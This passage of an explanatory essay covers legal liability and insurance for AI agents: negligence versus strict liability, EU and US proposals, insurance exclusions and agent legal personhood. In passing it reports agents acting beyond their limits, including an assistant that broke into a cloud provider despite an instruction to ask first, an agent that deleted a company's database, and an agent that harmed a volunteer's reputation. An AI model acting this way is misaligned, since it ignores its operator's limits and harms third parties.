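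By the same arithmetic, an operator under strict liability will pay for review only if it has more than $2,500 to lose, and will stop operating only if it has more than $30,000 to lose. Negligence leads operators to review at a slightly lower level of wealth, because review removes all liability. An operator with $2,200, for example, would review under negligence but not under strict liability. Strict liability can therefore make poor operators less careful than negligence would, which weakens the case for using it to protect against hobbyists.

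An operator nobody can find is in a similar position to one with no money. Suppose a rich operator expects to pay for only some of its incidents because victims can't trace the rest to it. Under strict liability, it will review if it expects to pay for more than 5% of incidents, but it will give up the task only if that share exceeds 60%. A rough system for identifying operators may therefore be enough to encourage care, but a much better one is needed to discourage tasks that aren't worth their risk.

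### What the model assumes

Under negligence, a court must determine how much care the operator took and how much it should have taken. If the operator keeps no log, the court may not be able to tell whether anyone reviewed the work. If judges think a written instruction is enough, operators will write instructions and do nothing more. Strict liability requires the court to know less, which is an advantage when the technology changes several times a year. The operator pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it has its own reasons to find out which precautions work.

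The example also assumes that the developer's conduct is fixed. If a developer offered a safer model that, with review, cut the chance of an incident to 1 in 20,000, the expected harm would fall to $2.50 and the total cost to $4.50, so the task would be worth running. Under strict liability, the operator would pay up to $3.50 more per task for that model. Under negligence, an operator who already reviews has no legal reason to pay extra, unless courts decide that reasonable care includes choosing a safe model. Strict liability for operators could therefore improve models indirectly, but only if operators can tell which models are safer.

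This version of the model leaves out what victims do. In practice, victims can often reduce the harm, for example by keeping backups. They have less reason to do so if strict liability means they are compensated in full, so legal systems usually reduce the damages awarded to careless victims.

The task may also benefit people who don't pay for it. If MJ Rathbun had worked as intended, scientists who use free software would have gained from its bug fixes, while its operator would have gained very little. If the task worth $8 to its operator were also worth $5 to others, it would be worth running at a cost of $12, but a strictly liable operator would still stop. This is one of the better arguments against strict liability for people who run agents on public projects. The counterargument is that without strict liability, volunteers such as Scott Shambaugh would bear the harm from experiments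 they never agreed to.

### Two European attempts

In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to draft a law combining the two rules. The attached draft made operators liable and divided them into frontend and backend operators, much as the 2019 expert group had. A company that uses a hosted agent would be the frontend operator, and the company hosting it would often be the backend operator. If both were liable, the victim could recover the full amount from either, and the two operators would settle their shares afterwards.

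Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. They could not avoid liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but they could rely on force majeure, an event outside anyone's control. An annex would list every high-risk system, using criteria including how severe and how likely the possible harm was and how autonomously the system made decisions. Operators of these systems would also have to carry insurance.

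The Parliament capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and for serious non-material harm that led to a provable financial loss. Victims of one incident would share the capped amount if their claims exceeded it. A cap affects an operator's decisions the same way having little money does, but these caps were too high to change the $50,000 example. They would matter far more if one agent damaged the property of thousands of people at once.

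For all other AI systems, operators would be liable unless they could prove they weren't at fault. They could do so by showing that they had met duties much like those in the 2019 expert report, including monitoring the system and installing available updates. The draft also sensibly required operators to compensate victims if an outsider had interfered with the system and couldn't be traced or couldn't pay.

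In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which kept national fault rules instead of adopting strict liability for operators, but made fault easier to prove. Under the proposal, courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise.

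A separate presumption dealt with causation. If the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output, or failure to produce one, had caused the damage, the court would presume that the fault had influenced the output, as long as this was reasonably likely. For example, if a company ignored the instructions for monitoring a recruitment agent and the agent unlawfully rejected an applicant, the applicant would not have to show how better monitoring would have changed the result. For systems outside the high-risk list, the presumption would apply only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. People using AI privately would face it only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set the conditions for running it when they were required and able to.

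The directive would have helped claimants with the part of negligence that agents make hardest to prove. It would not have helped people harmed by a careful operator, or discouraged careful operators from running too many risky tasks. The Commission planned to review after some years whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. But in February 2025 it announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Claims against operators in the European Union therefore still depend on each country's law.

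### The Singapore group's arguments

The working group convened by IMDA discussed strict liability as an answer to cases like Alice's, in which everyone may have been careful and a stranger is still harmed. Supporters emphasised that the victim would be compensated without having to trace the fault through a model's training, a product's design and a user's instructions, leaving the companies involved to argue over who should bear the cost. Supporters also thought that clear rules would make people more confident about using agents and encourage companies to give their products a narrower purpose and better safeguards.

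Opponents replied that strict liability has traditionally applied to dangerous activities or defective goods with a fairly clear scope. Unlike a reservoir, which can flood the land around it, a general-purpose agent can cause harm in many places and in ways nobody has listed. Companies might stay out of a market if they couldn't estimate their liability. This objection is strongest against a rule that covers every agent and every kind of loss.

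Another concern was that companies that had invested in testing and safeguards would be treated the same as those that hadn't. That is true after any one accident, but the objection is less convincing over time. In the example, the operator who reviews has one-fifth as many accidents and so pays one-fifth as much in damages. The objection would be more serious if accidents were so rare that most careless companies never had one. Some members also rejected the premise, arguing that even a responsible company chose to deploy an agent it knew to be unpredictable.

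The group also worried that users would become careless if liability shifted from them to companies further up the supply chain. Strict liability for the operator still gives the person who chooses the task an incentive to be careful, while strict liability for the developer alone would remove much of that incentive.

The discussion produced several middle options:

- Strict liability could apply only to specific high-risk uses of agents.
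- A limit could apply to the amount owed, or to how far from the agent the victim is. The group called this "one-hop, two-hop". A one-hop rule might compensate the cloud company that Alice's agent broke into but not the customers whose documents leaked.
- Strict liability could apply only where a business supplies consumers.
- Claimants could rely on presumptions, so that the defendant would have to disprove fault or causation.

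A list of high-risk uses gives businesses certainty but suits general-purpose agents poorly, because an agent can go from clearing an inbox to ranking job applicants in an afternoon. A better rule would depend on what the operator has enabled the agent to do, such as moving other people's money or running commands on outside systems without approval. Discouraging some activity also does the most good in those cases. Limits based on distance are easier to administer but hard to justify to the people beyond the limit, whose losses may be larger and who had even less chance to protect themselves.

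The group also considered making several companies jointly liable and naming one, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim, to pay the victim first. That company could then recover the others' shares of the payment. Members expected these proceedings to be slow because they would involve the same technical evidence as a negligence trial, but the victim would not have to wait for them.

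### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

None of these rules helps a victim if the operator cannot pay. The usual answer is compulsory insurance. Most countries require drivers to insure against harming others, however little they own. If the operator with $2,000 had to buy $50,000 of cover before running the task, its insurer would pay the victim and charge the operator for the risk. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $10 per task with review and $50 without. With review, the task would then cost the operator $12, so the operator would stop, just as a rich one would.

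This works only if the insurer can find out whether the operator reviews. If it can't, it must charge everyone the same, and reviewing doesn't lower anyone's premium. Insurers often deal with this problem by setting a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. Here the deductible would have to exceed $2,500 to make review worthwhile, but the operator doesn't have that much. Insurers need to see logs and permissions for the same reason courts do, but insurers can ask for them before anything goes wrong.

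Enforcing an insurance requirement would be harder for agents than for cars. The police can check a number plate, but nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw at home. Companies that sell access to models, process payments or host automated accounts could ask for proof of insurance, or include basic cover in the subscription and charge for it according to use. Someone running a free model on their own computer could avoid most of these checks. A requirement that reached only identifiable businesses would still be useful, but it would miss the operators with the fewest assets to lose in a lawsuit.

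A compensation fund can cover some of those cases. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. The 2019 expert group recommended similar funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified technology. A fund for agents could raise money from AI subscriptions or insurance premiums, and it should be able to reclaim payments from an operator who is later found. But a business might blame an unidentified outside agent for damage done by its own, and the harm from an attack like the one on Shambaugh would be hard to value in money.

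*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a broader fund that would dispense with fault for everyone. The stick is tort liability, and the net is no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly. The carrot is immunity from liability for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosure. Haykel wants policymakers to find ways of combining the three. No-fault compensation works well for victims but is a weak deterrent, because a careless operator pays the same flat levy as a careful one. Immunity has the same weakness as negligence, since a company that passed its audit could run the $8 task and leave strangers to bear the $10, unless a fund paid them and charged the company.

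### How insurers have responded

Many businesses that run agents may already have some insurance for them without knowing it. Insurers wrote most liability policies before agents existed, so the policies neither expressly cover nor exclude them, which the industry calls silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* relays a Financial Times report of 14 July 2026 on a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover and that the risks were "largely unpriced". The company insures AI agents itself, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary policies are inadequate. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports that the market has no clear standard and that vague wording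 could lead to disputed claims.

Silent cover gives operators the least incentive to take care, because they pay the same premium whether or not they use agents or review their work, and the insurer pays for the accident. An operator who relies on it would run the $8 task without review.

Insurers can end silent cover by excluding AI or by covering it explicitly. In the United States, much of the movement towards exclusions began with Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* confirms that it filed endorsements on generative AI that year. An endorsement is a page added to a policy to change its terms. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verisk's own description of three of them, all optional for insurers:

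- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

The wording is short and very broad. CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. Any agent built on a language model fits that definition, even if its task was booking a delivery. American courts have often read "arising out of" to require only a loose connection between the cause and the injury. If a builder uses an agent to schedule safety inspections, the agent skips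 one, and scaffolding falls on a passer-by, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though nothing the agent wrote hurt anyone. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies and could affect firms that use AI for scheduling and safety. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

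Even so, these three forms affect fewer agent accidents than their breadth suggests, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury, physical damage and a few wrongs like libel. If a company had run MJ Rathbun, CG 40 48 could have removed its cover for a libel claim. But standard policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they probably would not have paid for PocketOS's deleted database even without these forms. Losses from bad service or lost data usually fall under professional liability or cyber insurance.

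The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much wider exclusion, which Insurance Journal describes as "absolute", for professional liability, directors' and fiduciary insurance. It applies to the use or development of AI, failure to detect AI content from others, and breaches of legal duties concerning AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

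Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, argued that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. In July he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same report, expected insurers to adopt some version quickly but noted that aggressive exclusions make policies harder to sell, now that nearly every business uses AI. Verisk also planned to file similar options for small-business and farm policies during 2026. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked their policies.

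Cyber insurers have been less inclined to exclude AI. Assured (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from around April that QBE and Beazley were introducing lower caps on certain AI losses, including those from unauthorised use of a company's AI systems and regulatory fines for misusing AI. In August, however, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI, and QBE said it still covered conventional cyber incidents resulting from AI. The accounts are compatible, because a separate cap can reduce existing cover or provide limited cover where there was none.

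Cyber policies may also fail to cover an agent's accidents because they usually pay after a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that exposes customers' data through access its operator gave it may not have caused such an event. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers might classify this as a non-cyber event. Neither policy could then pay if the operator's cyber insurer treats the accident as a professional error and its professional liability insurer rejects the claim because it involves AI.

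Specialist policies are filling part of this gap. Munich Re and several startups, including Armilla, now sell standalone AI liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. A commercial property firm asked to insure its agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy instead, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies.

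When an operator's insurance excludes a loss, whether a stranger who suffers it is compensated depends on the operator's wealth. A large company must pay from its own funds, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A small one may be unable to pay damages, leaving the stranger with nothing. This is the best argument for requiring insurance, but a government that does so must first make sure that someone will sell it.

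### Pricing agents without a history of claims

One objection is that insurers don't know what to charge, because they normally set premiums from years of past claims and there are few claims involving agents. Claims Journal's interviewees called such risks hard to price. Insurers who charge too little lose money and leave the market, while those who charge too much make cover unaffordable for careful operators.

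Insurers have sold cover without good data before, including cyber insurance. They set low limits, renewed policies yearly and changed prices as claims arrived. They can also require precautions as a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes this as an alternative to excluding AI, by analogy with cyber insurers that make clients improve their security. Precautions such as a cap on the agent's payments or a restricted database token reduce the possible loss even if nobody knows how often the agent will fail.

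Agents also produce evidence much faster than drivers do. If an agent completes 15,000 similar tasks without an incident, we can be about 95% confident that its true incident rate is below 1 in 5,000. A company that runs 500 tasks a day reaches that total in a month. Harbor, the startup in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Blocking decisions would give it a more direct way to prevent claims than most insurers have.

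The evidence goes out of date quickly, however. A developer may replace the model the week after the 15,000th task, and the insurer then knows less than it thought. Ordinary tasks also reveal little about attackers, who look for untested cases. Human review may also become less effective than it is in the example. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that human safeguards are losing their effectiveness as agents carry out transactions autonomously, which could change how insurers assess and price them. An insurer should want to see how often reviewers catch mistakes before it gives a discount for human review.

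Many agents may fail together, which is a harder problem than missing data. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each running the reviewed task once. It should expect two incidents costing $100,000 in total, which a $10 premium from each operator would cover. If the failures are independent, it will rarely see more than six incidents. But if all the agents use one model and a single fault makes them all fail, the insurer will usually pay nothing and will occasionally owe $500 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, so better data on the average wouldn't help. The insurer needs enough capital to cover that loss, or a limit on how many clients may depend on the same model. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event.

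Governments sometimes share losses that private insurers can't bear alone, as the United States does for terrorism. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that government should act to build an AI insurance market because insurance can speed up the use of AI. Public support would need conditions, since operators and insurers have less reason to prevent the worst accidents if they expect the state to pay for them.

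Some accidents might be too large even for such a scheme. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. For a loss of that size, the threat of damages gives even a very rich company too little reason to take precautions, just as it does the operator with $2,000. Rules that apply before the agent runs would have to require those precautions.

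## Liability for developers or for the agent itself

The company that trained an agent's model can often pay for a $50,000 accident that an operator with $2,000 can't cover. This is one reason lawmakers in Europe and the United States want developers to bear more of the loss. A few scholars have suggested letting the agent itself hold money and be liable for the harm it causes.

### Why developers might pay

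A developer has more influence than anyone else over whether an agent follows its instructions. Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider despite her instruction to ask first, probably because of the model's training or the product's design, neither of which she could change. An instruction limits an agent only if the model follows it, so it would be odd to hold the operator alone responsible when the model doesn't.

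A developer can also repair a fault once for every operator. Suppose 50,000 operators use a model that misreads a certain kind of payment instruction. A check that catches the mistake would cost each of them $40, or $2 million in total, and some will never hear about the problem. The developer might correct the model for $300,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. For a fault in the model itself, that will usually be the developer.

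The third reason is that developers have more money to pay damages. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their most advanced models cause. One of the bill's findings is that such a disaster could be too large for any victim, deployer or downstream company to absorb or insure. That is true, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer as well. A company's wealth is also a poor reason to make it pay for accidents it could not have prevented.

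### What the operator still controls

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what a customer has let the agent access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have done no lasting harm if its access token had worked only on the test system. If developers paid for every such accident, their customers would have less reason to restrict tokens, keep backups or avoid giving agents jobs they are bad at.

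If developers had to pay for accidents, operators would still feel the cost of carelessness, because developers could charge careless customers more or make precautions a condition of service. But this works only if the developer can see what its customers are doing. A company that hosts agents could inspect their permissions and logs, and the threat of liability would encourage it to inspect a great deal, which many customers would dislike. A company that publishes a model for download can't inspect how people use it or correct the copies they already have. Strict liability would give that company a strong reason to stop publishing models, which would also deprive careful users of them.

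A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers whose products licensed professionals use. According to PYMNTS, developers could claim immunity only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. A doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is well placed to catch its mistakes, so granting immunity in exchange for disclosure makes some sense when the tool only suggests a diagnosis for the doctor to review. It makes much less sense when an agent changes a prescription before the doctor has reviewed the change.

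One practical way to divide responsibility is to imagine replacing one party at a time. If another careful operator would have had the same accident with the same product, the product is probably at fault. If almost any model could have done the same damage with the same permissions, the operator needs to explain the setup. Alice does well on this test. At PocketOS, both the agent's guess and the token's permissions contributed to the damage, so a court would have to divide the blame.

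### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. But an update that substantially modifies a product can make it count as new, so an agent that receives a different model every few months may soon come under the new rules.

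Under the Directive, software is now expressly a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Volunteers who write a free agent program would therefore not be liable under it, but a company that builds their program into something it sells would be liable for the program's defects. A commercial model that the program calls can still be a defective product.

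A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. The supplier of Alice's assistant warned her that it might act unexpectedly, but the warning would help the supplier very little if a court decided that people are entitled to expect an assistant not to break into servers.

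Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose that defence when the defect comes from something still within their control, such as a software update or the lack of one needed for safety. Control includes the ability to send updates, which most suppliers of agents have. But a supplier is not responsible for an owner's failure to install a security update it has sent, so the owner's duty to maintain the agent still matters.

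The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
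- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. It should be hard to use for agents, because the manufacturer could have found by testing that an assistant sometimes overrode instructions to ask before acting, even if nobody could have predicted that it would hack a particular company.

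These are large advantages over a negligence claim, but they help only some victims. Companies can't claim, because the right belongs to natural persons. The losses covered are death, injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Applied to losses like those in earlier examples, the results are disappointing:

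| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's costs after the break-in by Alice's assistant | No, because the claimant is a company |
| Money that thieves took using the leaked documents | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| PocketOS's deleted bookings | No, because a company used the data for business |
| Shambaugh's damaged reputation | No, because reputation is not among the losses covered |
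| Family photographs that an agent deleted | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| A broken arm from a machine that an agent controlled | Yes |

Most of the known harm from agents so far is financial or reputational, or was suffered by businesses. Victims of that harm will still have to rely on contract, negligence or some other national rule. The Directive will matter far more if agents begin to operate equipment in people's homes.

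It doesn't replace operator liability either. An operator becomes a manufacturer only by substantially modifying the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Anyone else who runs an agent carelessly remains liable under national law. The operator's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the operator later.

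### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and its courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and a federal court let a product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge thought the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

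Several members of Congress have proposed laws to settle who is liable, and the proposals differ most in whether a careful developer would still be liable. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is the narrowest. It concerns hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to set separate tests for operators and developers. According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

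A developer that took care would therefore have a defence, and an operator who had no idea that the agent might hack anyone would not be liable, which would protect Alice. A company like OpenAI could still be liable, because it already knew how well its models could hack when it tested them with some safeguards reduced. The dispute would be over whether its remaining safeguards were reasonable, and prosecutors would not have to find an employee who wanted the break-in.

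The test for developers has become stricter, or at least public descriptions of it have. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "Should have known" is closer to negligence, an unusually low threshold for a crime. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson he was unsure that amending the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

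Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is broader in that, according to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill is designed to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The people harmed by Alice's assistant would no longer have to prove which safeguard its developer should have added.

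Under such a law, most victims would sue the developer, because they could win without proving fault, and a careless operator might never appear in court. If the developer can then recover a share of the damages from the operator, both still have a reason to take care. If it can't, the law gives operators much of the protection that critics of developer liability worry about.

The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Covering unintended actions matters because existing hacking law fails where no human intended the access. Congress could still make this liability depend on carelessness, and that choice would matter a great deal to a developer with a good testing record. The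 liability rule applies to developers, so claims against operators would presumably continue under ordinary law.

Congress has enacted none of the three proposals. Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says it was introduced, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only that they planned to introduce it. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December and had one Republican backer.

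An older bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, is more explicit about operators. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text has separate liability sections for developers and deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation. A deployer could also ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

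That last rule moves the claim up the supply chain and keeps the operator as a fallback defendant. It would help a shop that bought a faulty sales agent from a large company. It would be much less suitable where the damage came from permissions the operator itself gave the agent, so a court should check what the operator did before dismissing it from the case.

LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, suggested letting people sue both developers and deployers under the federal hacking law for an agent's cyberattack, and holding both strictly liable if the attack causes death or serious physical injury. Limiting strict liability to physical harm leaves out most of the losses agents cause now, but it makes the potential cost easier to estimate and insure.

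### Lawsuits under existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify what would happen if they didn't.

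This sounds like support for developer liability, but the administration has also tried to limit it. Under a March 2026 White House framework, as summarised by The Fulcrum, developers should not be liable for third parties who misuse their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if "misuse" covers only customers who deliberately do harm, but not if it includes those who give an agent too much access and are then surprised by what it does.

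Courts can adapt existing negligence law to new facts now, without waiting for Congress. But somebody has to be harmed first, find a defendant and spend years on a case that may settle before it sets a precedent. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Legal experts told Eastland that existing liability law might not be strong enough to rely on.

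### Who ends up with the bill

A developer can lose a lawsuit and still avoid the cost if its contracts pass the loss to someone else. Terms of service commonly include clauses that do this. A disclaimer denies that the product is fit for any particular purpose. A cap limits what the customer can recover, often to the fees paid over some recent period. An indemnity makes the customer repay the developer if a third party sues it.

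Suppose a small shop pays $20 a month for an agent, under terms that cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. The agent wipes a supplier's database, causing $50,000 of damage. If the supplier recovers that sum from the shop, the shop can get at most $240 back from the developer. The supplier never agreed to the cap, so it can sue the developer for the full amount. But if the terms also require the shop to indemnify the developer, the developer can demand the $50,000 from the shop. The shop then bears the whole loss, or as much of it as it can pay.

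The law restricts such terms unevenly. In Singapore, the Unfair Contract Terms Act stops a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and lets it exclude liability for other negligent harm only where that is reasonable. The same test applies to indemnities that businesses demand from consumers. An indemnity that made Alice pay for a break-in she had told the assistant to ask about would be hard to call reasonable. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Small businesses usually have less protection, because courts assume that companies can look after themselves, even when one is a shop that couldn't negotiate the other's terms.

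Some American proposals address this imbalance. The AI LEAD Act has a title on unconscionable limits to liability, meaning terms too unfair to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would do more for small companies. According to the institute's summary, the bill would void any contract between businesses that shifts liability away from a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. A blanket rule may be too strict when two large companies have negotiated the price of a risk, but it is sensible for standard terms that nobody can change.

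The same bill would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any responsible company. That company can then claim contribution from the others based on each one's share of responsibility for the harm. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the model's developer, 30% to the company that built the agent and 20% to the operator. If the victim collects the full amount from the developer, the developer can claim $30,000 from the agent company and $20,000 from the operator.

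If the operator has only $2,000, joint liability makes the developer cover the missing $18,000, unless the law spreads the shortfall among those who can pay. Spreading it in proportion to their shares would add $11,250 to the developer's bill and $6,750 to the agent company's. Without joint liability, each company would owe only its own share and the victim would receive $82,000. Joint liability also gives developers a reason to find out who their operators are, since they would have to cover the share of any operator who couldn't be traced.

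Under joint liability, a developer with 5% of the responsibility could have to pay almost everything, which is unfair. Many American states therefore apply joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of fault, often half. This protects developers who played a minor part in an accident, but the victim again bears the risk that the operator can't pay.

### Making the agent a legal person

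Companies can own property, sign contracts and appear in court without being human, so some writers have asked whether an AI agent could do the same. The European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission's expert group rejected the idea as unnecessary in 2019, and the Parliament's resolution of October 2020 started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

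Legal status for an agent would help a victim only if the agent had at least some money, an entry in a public register and a representative who could receive legal papers. The register would also have to specify what the legal person is. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched it between models, and the agent could edit its own character file. If someone had copied it onto another computer, it would not be obvious which copy owed a debt. Company law avoids this problem because a company is an entry in a register and remains the same company even when all its staff leave. An agent's legal status could similarly belong to a registered account, whatever software was using the account.

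The best argument for such a status concerns agents whose owners have died, disappeared or successfully hidden. If an abandoned agent holds $5,000 in cryptocurrency, the victim would want to claim that money because no owner can be made to pay. Shipping law has a useful precedent. Claimants can bring certain claims against a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship even if its owner stays away. This works because a ship is valuable and hard to hide in a harbour. A court can't seize cryptocurrency in the same way unless someone who holds the key cooperates, so a bank or similar custodian would have to hold the agent's money.

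The operators who would register an agent as a legal person and fund it are mostly the ones victims could find anyway. Someone who installs a free agent at home and wants to stay anonymous will not set up a legal person for it first. Platforms could refuse unregistered agents, but a platform able to do that could instead require the operator's identity, which would be more useful.

A different argument is that owning property might influence the agent's behaviour. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AI systems would have more to gain from cooperating with people if they could own things and enforce contracts. That proposal concerns systems whose own goals conflict with human ones, so it gives little support to fining a booking assistant. A user might change the assistant's instructions so that it avoids fines, but then the fine works by influencing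 the user, whom the law could fine directly.

The strongest objection to making agents legal persons is that people could act through them to avoid liability, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn in *Of, for, and by the people*. For example, an operator could give each agent $1,000, let it run risky tasks and collect the profits every evening. If one caused $50,000 of damage, the victim would get at most $1,000, and the operator would start another agent.

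Business owners can already limit their personal liability by dividing a business into companies with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was hit by a New York taxi whose owner was a company with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The man behind it allegedly owned nine more companies like it. New York's highest court held that splitting the business up this way was not in itself enough to make him pay personally. Courts can hold an owner liable for using a company as a personal instrument, but victims have to prove it, and they often fail. If AI agents were themselves liable, their operators could limit liability in the same way more easily, because an agent is cheaper to create than a taxi company.

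Lawmakers could answer this objection by requiring a large reserve or insurance and letting victims claim any unpaid damages from the operator. These conditions would make legal personality for AI much less harmful but also much less useful, because the operator would still be liable and lawmakers could require the reserve anyway. The Future of Life Institute's bill takes the simpler course of denying AI legal personality and barring the defence that a model acted on its own.

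### Deposits without personhood

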